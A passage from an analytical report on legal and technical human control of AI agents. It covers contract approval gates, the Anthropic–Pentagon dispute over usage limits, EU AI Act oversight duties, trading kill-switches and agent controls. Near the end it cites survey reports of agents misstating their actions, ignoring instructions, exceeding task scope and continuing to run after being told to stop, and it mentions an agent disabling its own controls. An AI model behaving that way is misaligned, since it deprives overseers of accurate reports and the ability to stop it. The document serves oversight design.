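> 3. The Provider must ensure that the software (a) cannot send an order above the limit in paragraph 1 until a person named in the Schedule has approved it; (b) records the time of every order, approval and stop instruction, and makes these records available to the Buyer; and (c) sends no order more than 60 seconds after the Buyer tells it to stop.
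>
> 4. The Provider must indemnify the Buyer against loss caused by a breach of paragraph 3, despite any limit on liability elsewhere in this contract. The Buyer may end this contract if the Provider breaches paragraph 3.

The second sentence of paragraph 1 stops the agent from splitting a £40,000 purchase into five orders of £8,000. The provider's contract would need to repeat the definition of the limit and attach the same Schedule.

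The table applies the clause to three events: the software sends a £40,000 order that nobody approved; an assistant manager who is not in the Schedule approves a £40,000 order; and the software sends a £9,000 order and, five minutes later, the hotel tells it to stop.

| Event | Seller that agreed to the clause | Outside seller without notice | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unapproved £40,000 order | The hotel is not bound, and the seller cannot claim the price | The hotel is probably bound, and the seller can claim if it refuses to pay | Must cover the hotel's loss |
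| Approval without authority | The hotel is normally not bound | The hotel is probably bound, because the seller did not know that approval was needed | Liable only if the software let someone outside the Schedule approve the order |
| Stop instruction after a £9,000 order | The hotel is bound if the seller has accepted | The same | Not liable, unless the software sent further orders after 60 seconds |

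In the first event, the outside seller's claim may be much smaller than the price. If the hotel refuses the beds and the seller resells them for £34,000 after spending £1,000 on storage and advertising, the hotel owes about £7,000. It can recover that from the provider under paragraph 4 if the provider has the money. Without the words about limits on liability, a cap or disclaimer in the provider's standard terms might defeat the hotel's claim. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that disclaimers placing all responsibility on the user may be hard to enforce in the US, where courts can refuse to apply an unconscionable term.

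The seller that agreed to the clause takes a risk if it starts making the beds before approval arrives, but the hotel will have to pay for any beds it puts in its rooms. Some sellers may want the contract to give the hotel a veto instead of requiring its prior approval. Under one option in the European Law Institute draft, an unexpected action binds a party unless it promptly tells the other side that it rejects the action. This suits a seller that ships within the hour, but an order stands if the hotel's manager is on holiday and nobody rejects it in time.

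In the second event, a seller with the Schedule can see that the assistant manager's name is missing. The hotel might still be bound if its finance director had told the seller that the assistant manager could approve the order, because the hotel itself would have created the seller's belief in her authority. An outside seller could also be suspicious of a large order and phone to check. If the assistant manager confirms the order, her job may give her apparent authority. If her job does not, and nothing else binds the hotel, the seller may have a claim against her personally. *Breach of Warranty of Authority*, by Ham, explains that a person who purports to contract for someone else impliedly promises to have the authority to do so, but software that confirms an order can't be sued on such a promise.

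Whether the provider is in breach depends on how she gave the approval. If the software accepted her own login, the provider has broken paragraph 3. If she borrowed a listed manager's password, the software probably did all the hotel could expect, and the hotel bears the loss.

In the third event, the order was within the limit, so nobody has broken the contract. If the seller hasn't accepted, the order is normally only an offer, and the hotel can withdraw it by telling the seller. Instructing the hotel's own software to stop does not withdraw the offer. The hotel could have the stop function also send a withdrawal to every seller with a pending order, or it could negotiate a right to cancel within two hours, which sellers will probably charge for. The records matter most here, because the agent may have sent the order only seconds before or after it should have stopped.

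### What providers and public buyers require

Companies that supply AI models also require human review in their terms. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" a high-risk recommendation, "with the authority to change or modify it", before anyone gives it as advice to an individual or uses it to implement a decision. High-risk areas include law, medicine, credit and insurance. The reviewer needs relevant training or experience, and a licence where the law requires one, and remains responsible for the result. Anthropic's 2025 *Usage policy update* limited the human-review requirement to consumer-facing uses, but the current requirements apply to anyone who uses its products for such recommendations.

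For equipment capable of high-risk physical actions, the policy requires a qualified person who can watch it and stop it at any time. Limits such as those on speed or force must come from the equipment itself or from a controller that does not depend on the model's output. A spending limit also benefits from this separation, because a limit does not constrain an agent that can change it.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The actions covered include transactions, and the areas include essential government services. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI does not specify in this rule what the reviewer must know or be able to change, so a deployer could argue that a quick click counts as review.

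The hotel's bed order probably falls outside both policies because it does not seriously affect any individual, but a benefits refusal would fall within OpenAI's. A UK benefits office might lawfully refuse claims by software alone, with the statutory safeguards, and still breach OpenAI's terms. OpenAI could then withdraw access, but the claimant is not a party to those terms, and the breach would not normally make the refusal invalid. OpenAI can also change its policy, and it announced its latest changes only 30 days before they took effect. An office that wants a stable rule should therefore put one in its own contract.

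Government buyers may get different terms. Anthropic's policy allows it to tailor use restrictions for some government customers if it considers the safeguards adequate, and OpenAI grants case-by-case exceptions. OpenAI's principles for national security partnerships rule out high-stakes decisions "without appropriate human judgment and accountability", but people can disagree about what is appropriate. Both companies' contracts with the US military raise the same difficulty.

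Public buyers can also set their own terms. The EU's voluntary model clauses for public bodies that buy AI require the supplier of a high-risk system to build in measures for human oversight. A benefits office using these clauses would get a system its officials could oversee, but it would still have to appoint those officials and give them time to read the files. The office could also require a test before accepting the software, in which an official overrides a recommended refusal. It would pay the supplier only if the software then paid the claim and sent no refusal letter.

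## A contract clause put to the test by the Pentagon

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which has used the name Department of War since September 2025, pressed its AI suppliers to allow every lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused, and the department excluded it as a supplier. OpenAI signed a contract that includes a clause on human control. The department is much harder to bind than a hotel or a furniture seller because it writes many of the rules on human control and can exclude a supplier from defence work.

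### Two restrictions and a deadline

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for defence work permitted many uses, including offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes these terms as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce them through the software or see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

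In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment, and the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

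On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He formally designated it a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two statutes.

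OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out.

### What OpenAI's clause prohibits

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. It also quotes the contract's main paragraph on weapons and decisions, which the table breaks down phrase by phrase.

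| Wording | Effect |
|---|---|
| The department may use the system "for all lawful purposes" | Permits everything the law allows |
| "consistent with applicable law, operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols" | Refers to the department's own needs and procedures without naming any |
| The system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" | Looks like a ban, though "independently" leaves room for a system that helps a person direct them |
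| "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Limits the ban to cases where some other rule already requires a human |
| Nor will it take over decisions "that require approval by a human decisionmaker under the same authorities" | Applies the same limit to other high-stakes decisions |
| Under Directive 3000.09, dated 25 January 2023, AI in autonomous systems must undergo "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" | Concerns testing before deployment, not who decides |

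The words about law, regulation and department policy turn an apparent ban into a promise to follow rules that exist elsewhere, so the clause restricts only what those rules restrict. Suppose the hotel's software provider prohibited purchases without a manager's approval "wherever the hotel's purchasing policy requires approval". The hotel could delete that requirement from its policy and then let the software buy unsupervised without breaching the contract.

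The main policy on weapons is Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. It allows weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Such weapons must pass tests and, in most cases, a review by senior officials before development and again before use. The Deputy Secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

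The clause may therefore prohibit less than it seems to, even under present policy. It applies where policy "requires human control", and the department could argue that the directive requires only human judgement, which a commander exercises by deciding to launch the weapon. OpenAI could reply that the two phrases must mean the same thing in this contract, since otherwise the ban would hardly ever apply. That reply has some merit, because courts try to avoid readings that leave a term without effect. But the department can avoid the argument by changing the directive. The Deputy Secretary approved the 2023 version, and replacing it does not require a vote in Congress.

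### Whether later changes in the law count

OpenAI maintains that the contract holds the department to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons in force in early 2026, even if the government later relaxes them. According to the company, the contract refers to those laws and policies "as they exist today". Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, wrote on X that the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

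Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that the wording OpenAI published does not freeze the law. "Lawful" and "applicable" normally refer to the law in force when a party performs the contract. In a 1911 case, for example, the Supreme Court refused to enforce a railroad's promise of free lifetime travel to an injured couple, because Congress had since banned free passes. Parties who want to fix the law, mostly in international investment agreements, use an express "freezing clause", and OpenAI's published wording does not include one.

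The contract cites Directive 3000.09 by date only in the sentence about testing. Howard and Versweyveld read that sentence as a description of existing policy, not a promise. Their reading is open to doubt, since the sentence uses the word "must" and a dated reference usually means the version from that date. But even on OpenAI's reading, the date would fix only the testing requirements, because the sentence on human control has no date.

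Howard and Versweyveld's closest precedent is *United States v. Winstar Corp.*, a 1996 Supreme Court case. During the savings and loan crisis, federal regulators had persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising favourable accounting treatment. Congress abolished that treatment in 1989. The banks' contracts required them to comply with "all applicable statutes", which, as Howard and Versweyveld read the case, included statutes Congress passed later. The new law therefore applied to the banks despite the promise.

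The banks still won. The Court held that the government had taken on the risk of a change in the law and was liable in damages for breaking its promise. Under Winstar, a contract cannot stop Congress from changing the law, but it can make the government pay for the change. OpenAI would have trouble using this part of the decision. In the published clause, the government does not clearly promise to bear the cost of a new policy, and a supplier that still gets paid loses little money when the department uses its model in a new way.

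The government also has a defence called the sovereign acts doctrine. It does not owe damages if a law or order it issues for the public generally prevents it from keeping one of its own contracts. Howard and Versweyveld cite a 2008 appeal decision, *Conner Bros. Construction Co. v. Geren*, that treats the doctrine as "inherent in every government contract". The builder in that case had lost access to an army base after the attacks of September 2001, so the doctrine can cover military orders as well as statutes.

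The sovereign acts doctrine has limits. The government relied on it in Winstar and lost, partly because the new statute targeted the accounting treatment that regulators had promised. A general statute on autonomous weapons would probably count as a sovereign act, but a directive the department wrote mainly to escape its contract with OpenAI might not.

The department is unlikely to need this defence. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI whom Howard and Versweyveld quote, points out that the department can change its own policies "whenever it wants", and a clause that follows department policy would then permit whatever the new policy permits.

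A contract can avoid the problem by stating the standard itself, as in "The system will not select and attack a target unless a person has approved that attack, whatever Department policy permits." This wording leaves the law free to change and commits the customer to do less with the product than the law allows, as customers often do when they accept a software licence. Congress could still override the clause by passing a law, but a new directive would not change its meaning. Anthropic's two restrictions were of this kind, and the department would not sign them.

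On 2 March, OpenAI announced an addition to its Pentagon contract under which the system shall not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, including through personal data that the department buys commercially. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. The addition specifies what is prohibited, but it begins "Consistent with applicable laws" and covers only deliberate surveillance. It does not change the contract's sentence on human control.

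### Keeping control of the system

OpenAI relies on more than the contract's wording. It runs the model on cloud servers, keeps full discretion over its "safety stack" (the protective software around the model), and has engineers with security clearance working with the government. It expects these arrangements to let it independently verify that nobody crosses the red lines. Anthropic could not observe the department's use of Claude as closely. OpenAI's contract may therefore have weaker wording on weapons but make misuse easier to detect.

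OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model running on the weapon itself, which its cloud-only contract does not allow. That is persuasive for a drone that has lost its radio link, but less so for a weapon that stays connected, because a model in a data centre could pick the target and send the coordinates. The safety software might block such a request, but the protection would then depend on OpenAI's settings rather than on where the servers are. According to a press account that the San Francisco court describes, Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in an internal memo, though he was writing about a competitor hours after losing the department's business.

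OpenAI can also end the contract if the department violates its terms, but this remedy has the same weakness as the clause. If the department changes its policy first and then uses the model as the new policy allows, it has probably not violated the terms, and OpenAI would need some other right to end the contract.

### Two rulings on excluding a supplier

Anthropic challenged its exclusion in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. The courts had to decide whether the government could exclude a supplier in this way. They did not decide whether a clause on human control is enforceable, so the rulings do not settle what would happen if the department breached OpenAI's contract.

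On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco granted Anthropic summary judgment on almost every claim, deciding them without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code lets the department exclude a supplier because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin held that Anthropic did not fit this definition. The company could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it, and the department and its cloud providers tested each new model before use. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

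The government's conduct also suggested that it did not fear sabotage. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here". Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had wrongly denied it a hearing beforehand. But, as she noted, the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", so winning the case could not make it accept the two restrictions.

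The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. The case concerned section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That section covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, among other harms. Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority, pointed out that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks for government users. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also left the department unsure that the model would work when needed.

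The result depended heavily on the meaning of two verbs. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, reports in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition requires a bad motive, so on this reading a supplier that openly builds a refusal into its product can be a supply chain risk.

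The two courts also considered different stages of the product's life. Lin looked at the installed model, which Anthropic could not alter. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department could not use old versions forever, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Bot Mutiny adds that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under her narrower statute. On free speech, however, the two rulings are hard to reconcile. Lin found that the government had punished criticism, while the majority found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's conclusion: "The nub of this dispute was contractual".

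Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The statute lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she read it as covering only "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She objected that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk once it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the department considers unreasonable.

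Her objection matters for OpenAI too. OpenAI's discretion over the safety software is probably its best protection against misuse, but it also lets the company deny the department a function. If the majority's reading stands, a supplier that can technically enforce its limits may be more likely to be excluded than one that has only a promise that they will be respected.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States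 Department of War* lists the case as still open in November. The exclusion under the 2018 Act remains in force. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it in April, when it weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military procurement during a conflict, MeriTalk reported.

### Two sets of human instructions

Anthropic and the department agreed that people should control AI weapons but disagreed about who should set the limits. Anthropic wanted a fixed limit on what commanders could hand over to Claude. The department wanted its own officials to decide, within the law, when a human was necessary. As with the official and the engineer in the benefits example, a rule that human instructions prevail over AI outputs could not have settled this dispute.

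Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Whether that was fair depends on how a supplier's limit is enforced. If the limit exists only in the contract, an officer can order a prohibited use and the model may carry it out. The supplier can complain afterwards, but the officer's instruction prevails at the time. According to Lin's findings, Anthropic's two restrictions are limits of this kind.

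If the supplier trains a limit into the model, the model refuses requests that exceed it, and the supplier's instruction prevails. Something similar happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the agency's staff, and Anthropic then worked with the government and its partners to enable those requests.

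Michael also stated that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had wanted the department to phone the company for permission whenever it needed an exception. Such a procedure would require a supplier's employee to approve exceptions during a military operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage restrictions. Still, the department had good reason to reject such a procedure, because commanders are accountable if a delayed order leads to deaths, and a supplier's employee generally is not.

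A supplier has a stronger case for a limit when the limit concerns what the product can do. An officer's rank does not make a model more accurate, and Amodei defended the weapons restriction largely on this ground. He made a similar point about surveillance, warning that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. But the surveillance restriction also rests on a view of what a democracy should permit, which legislators normally decide. Anthropic argued that the law had not kept up with the technology. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it wanted one.

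A contract can reduce this conflict by stating who decides whether a planned use is allowed and what happens to the service during a disagreement. In the dispute over the overseas operation, an Anthropic executive had asked a software contractor a question. Michael treated the question as evidence that the company was a risk, although Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. A clause could have sent the question to a named officer and kept the model running: "The Supplier may object to a use by writing to the officer named in the Schedule. The service continues while they resolve the objection, but until then the system may not attack a target without a person's approval." The department would probably have resisted the last condition, because it temporarily imposes the limit the department had refused.

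## Building the power to override and stop into the system

The hotel had to negotiate for an approval gate and a way to stop its purchasing agent. Article 14 of the EU AI Act will soon require such controls in high-risk systems, regardless of the contract. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, so the requirement can cover the benefits office's software.

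### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things that a high-risk system must enable its overseers to do. The table applies them to the benefits office.

| The overseer must be able to | Example in the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults | The official knows that the tax figures may include jobs that have ended, and can see if refusals suddenly double |
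| Remain aware of automation bias | The screen reminds the official that recommendations are sometimes wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | The official knows that a score of 80 reflects the size of an income mismatch, not an 80% chance of fraud |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output | The official grants a claim that the system recommended refusing |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | The official stops the nightly run without cutting off anyone's existing payments |

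Overriding an output settles one claim, while stopping the system affects every claim in the queue. Someone also has to decide in advance what counts as a "safe state" for the system to stop in. For a benefits system, it would probably mean existing payments continue and unsent refusals are held.

The provider can build these measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to put in place. The measures need only be appropriate and proportionate, so a provider might leave much of the work to the deployer, for example by stating in the manual that an official must read each file before refusing a claim.

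Article 14 mostly gives people powers they are not required to use. An output can take effect before anyone looks at it, as long as somebody could have overridden it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) therefore argues that a system can comply with Article 14 and still produce solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. The result in SCHUFA would have been the same if someone had been able to override the output but had not done so.

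The Act also leaves some systems out. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that SCHUFA's scoring counts as an "AI system" under the Act's definition, and a program that only compares two income figures might not count either. A provider may also decide for itself that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, for instance because it only supports a human assessment. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can make even a supporting recommendation very influential, and that no authority checks the provider's decision before the system goes on sale. The provider must still register the system in an EU database, according to the law firm Cooley.

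### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 does require human approval in one case, remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Suppose data protection law allows a stadium to use cameras to check visitors against a list of banned fans. If the cameras match a visitor to the list, staff may not turn the visitor away because of the match until two such people have each confirmed it.

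If each checker accepted one false match in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept only one in a hundred. But both look at the same blurred image and know that the computer has found a match, so their mistakes will often coincide. The stadium can reduce this problem by hiding each checker's answer from the other.

The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The exception is large because police and border authorities are among the most likely users, and a false match can lead to an arrest.

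Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, police who use such a system to search recorded footage for a particular suspect also generally need authorisation, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decisions the courts can review. If the request fails, they must stop immediately and delete the personal data linked to the search. They may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect on anyone based solely on the system's output.

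### The deployer's duties and the new dates

Article 26 mainly concerns the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and tell people when a listed high-risk system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. If registration is compulsory, a public authority may not use a high-risk system that it finds is missing from the EU database.

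The article also requires a deployer to suspend use of the system if it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions. The deployer must then inform the provider or distributor and the regulator. A benefits office that discovers thousands of refusals based on out-of-date wages might therefore have to switch the system off, whereas Article 14 only ensures that the office is able to do so.

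Deployers must keep the automatic system logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. That may be too short for a claimant who learns of a mistake after nine months. An office would do better to keep logs for as long as people can challenge its decisions, subject to data protection law.

None of these duties applies yet. Most would have started in August 2026, but the technical standards that providers need were late, and the EU postponed the duties through Regulation 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026. Under the Council of the EU's text, they start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment and benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* confirms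 that they also apply to the deployer's duties.

Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt from the new duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A benefits office that installed its software in 2026 and makes no significant design changes may therefore have until then, but a new system put into service in 2028 must comply from the start. Until the Act applies, an office can copy the five requirements into its contract with the provider.

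### Why the duty on automation bias is hard to enforce

Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first EU provision to explicitly mention a cognitive bias. They expect regulators to struggle with it, partly because awareness is a state of mind. A provider could argue that a warning in the manual is enough. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading because the Act requires effective oversight, but a regulator would then have to show that the warning had failed.

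A single wrong decision is weak evidence of automation bias, because an official who wrongly follows a recommendation may have trusted the software too much or may have misread the file. Psychologists usually demonstrate the bias with experiments covering many decisions, but re-creating an office's work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier consider expert evidence more practical, such as a psychologist's analysis of the time stamps on past decisions.

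There may also be no agreed correct answer to compare the decision with. In their example, the provider of recruitment software treats a selection as fair if every group's success rate is at least 80% of the most successful group's. The software picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's success rate is 75% of the men's. An overseer who accepts the list may have relied too heavily on the software, or may have examined the candidates and found the selection fair. EU discrimination law does not depend on the provider's 80% figure.

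The duty also falls mainly on the provider, which has less influence over the problem than the deployer. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the deployer decides how many files an official must clear each day. Article 26 does not mention automation bias, although Laux and Ruschemeier argue that its requirements on training and support should cover it. A provider anxious to comply might also encourage officials to reject too many outputs, including correct recommendations to grant a claim.

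They propose that the technical standards require providers, and ideally deployers, to follow current research on how people work with AI. That would help, but we think regulators will achieve more by enforcing duties they can check, such as those on staffing and logs, than by trying to establish what an official was aware of.

### Vietnam's ban on disabling human control

The EU rules require someone to build and staff the controls. Vietnam's AI law also prohibits interfering with them. Article 7, as translated in Việt Nam News' *Law on Artificial Intelligence Part 1*, bans "obstructing, disabling or distorting" the mechanisms for human supervision, intervention and control that the law specifies. The law took effect on 1 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Artificial Intelligence including measures regarding prohibited acts enters into force*.

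The ban extends beyond providers. If the law required an approval gate in a benefits system, the ban would cover a manager who switched the gate off to clear a backlog. "Distorting" may also cover subtler changes, such as a new screen with a large "refuse" button and an override option hidden behind three menus. Vietnam also requires providers of high-risk systems to design them for human intervention, and deployers to keep intervention possible during use. According to Việt Nam News' *Law on Artificial Intelligence Part 3*, AI does not replace the authority of decision-makers designated by law, who must review its results.

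The law excludes AI used only for defence, security or encryption. It also binds only organisations and individuals, so an AI agent that disabled its own controls would not itself commit the prohibited act. The authorities would have to find a person or company that had committed it.

### What trading firms learned

Securities markets have more experience than most industries in controlling software that acts faster than people. In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), requires brokers with direct access to a market to have controls reasonably designed to prevent orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. The controls act before an order reaches the market, so they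 do not depend on someone noticing the error in time.

The rule also requires the broker to review the controls every year and its chief executive to certify that they comply, Mondaq reports. A broker may use another company's risk software only if it keeps exclusive control of the software and checks it rather than just taking the supplier's word, according to the National Law Review. The hotel could reasonably apply the same standard to its provider's promise that the purchasing agent cannot exceed £10,000.

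In the EU, Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue they use. They must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must shut down automatically and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on.

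The US trading firm Knight Capital lacked adequate controls when a faulty software installation on 1 August 2012 left its order router unable to recognise filled orders. The router kept sending more, and in 45 minutes it sent over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 from customers, according to UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*. Knight traded more than 397 million shares and lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that the loss pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy.

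Before the market opened, one of Knight's internal systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and identified an error, Advisor.ca reports. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

The SEC (2013) brought its first case under the market access rule against Knight, which paid $12 million to settle. The agency found that Knight lacked adequate safeguards and had not properly reviewed the ones it had. For example, Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which would have revealed the fault almost at once. The rule already required Knight to install limits, but that legal duty could not stop any orders by itself.

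A kill function would have reduced the loss but would not have undone the trades already made. If the loss had grown evenly, stopping the router after five minutes would still have cost Knight about $51 million.

Firms still make mistakes with these controls. *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, criticises firms for setting limits too high for their business and for changing them during the day without proper approval. Some also fail to reverse temporary changes to limits, or rely on several separate controls without considering the total. The hotel could make the same mistakes by raising its agent's limit to £50,000 for a refurbishment and forgetting to lower it, or by running five agents that can each spend £10,000.

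### Controls for an AI agent

An AI agent needs similar controls, but it can usually take a wider range of actions than a trading program. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) analysed 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 6,623 reports of an agent handling a task in a way the user did not expect. The percentages below are shares of those reports, not failure rates, and many of the reports came from coding forums.

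The hotel should start by giving the purchasing agent its own account instead of a manager's login, so that it can limit the agent's access and tell from the records which orders the agent sent. The account should let the agent read catalogues and send orders, but not see guest records, change bank details or raise its own limit. Any other agent it calls on should get only the access it needs for its part of the job.

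Action limits restrict what the agent can do with that access. The hotel might cap each seller's orders at £10,000 a day, the monthly total at £60,000 and the number of orders at 20 an hour. The payment system should enforce these limits, because instructions to the agent are much weaker. In 13.0% of the reports, an agent did not follow an explicit instruction, and in 7.5% it acted outside the scope of its task. The hotel should also limit running time and computing costs, since the most common complaint (15.4%) was that an agent kept running or using resources without making progress.

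An approval gate handles orders above the limit and actions that are hard to reverse. It should show the manager the seller, goods, price and terms, and then release only that exact order. If the agent changes the quantity afterwards, the order should go back for approval. This matters because in 11.5% of the reports, an agent had departed from the expected course of work, such as a plan the user had approved. The hotel must also decide what happens if the manager does not answer. A furniture order could lapse after two days.

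A gate works only if someone has time to operate it. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "span of control" from management theory, where it means the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. They consider it crucial to establish how many agents a human expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or error. If a manager needs four minutes to check an order and has an hour a day, they can check 15 orders. If the agent sends 40 a day, the hotel needs another manager or a higher limit. Still, users complained more often about agents that took consequential actions without asking (4.2%) than about unnecessary requests for permission (1.2%).

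The log should record the instruction, the order, what the manager saw, who approved it and when. The record has to come from the systems that carry out the actions, not from the agent's summary, because in 10.3% of the reports an agent misstated what it had done. The agent should not have permission to edit the log. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, and the failures those users rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice.

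Staff must be able to stop the agent even if the model doesn't respond correctly. Typing "stop" works only if it does, and it may fail to even when its output shows no sign of refusal. One user reported that an agent "apologized 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times" while it kept running. A separate control should cancel the agent's credentials, end its program and block its connections, and do the same for any agents it has started. Hotel staff should be able to use this control without calling the provider, and they should practise using it. They should also check what the stop leaves unfinished, such as an order for beds with a deposit paid but no delivery arranged.

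The hotel also needs a way to reverse what the agent did before it stopped. The hotel can restore a changed file from a backup, but it can cancel an accepted order only if the seller agrees or the contract allows it. Where possible, the agent should take a reversible step first, such as reserving the beds for 24 hours instead of buying them. In the benefits office, staff can restore a payment and correct a letter, but they may not be able to get back a home that the claimant lost in the meantime.

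### The delegation envelope

Requiring an agent to get approval for every action would defeat much of the purpose of using one. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) suggests approving a set of actions in advance, called a delegation envelope. The agent acts freely inside the envelope, asks a person about actions at its edge, and must either refer anything outside it to someone with authority or do nothing.

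An action *a* belongs to the envelope *D* only if it meets four conditions:

*a* ∈ *D* if and only if S(*a*) and E(*a*) and M(*a*) and I(*a*)

S means the action fits the task, E means it rests on permitted evidence, M means it uses a permitted method, and I means the agent has institutional authority for it. An agent can therefore find the right answer but lack the authority to act on it.

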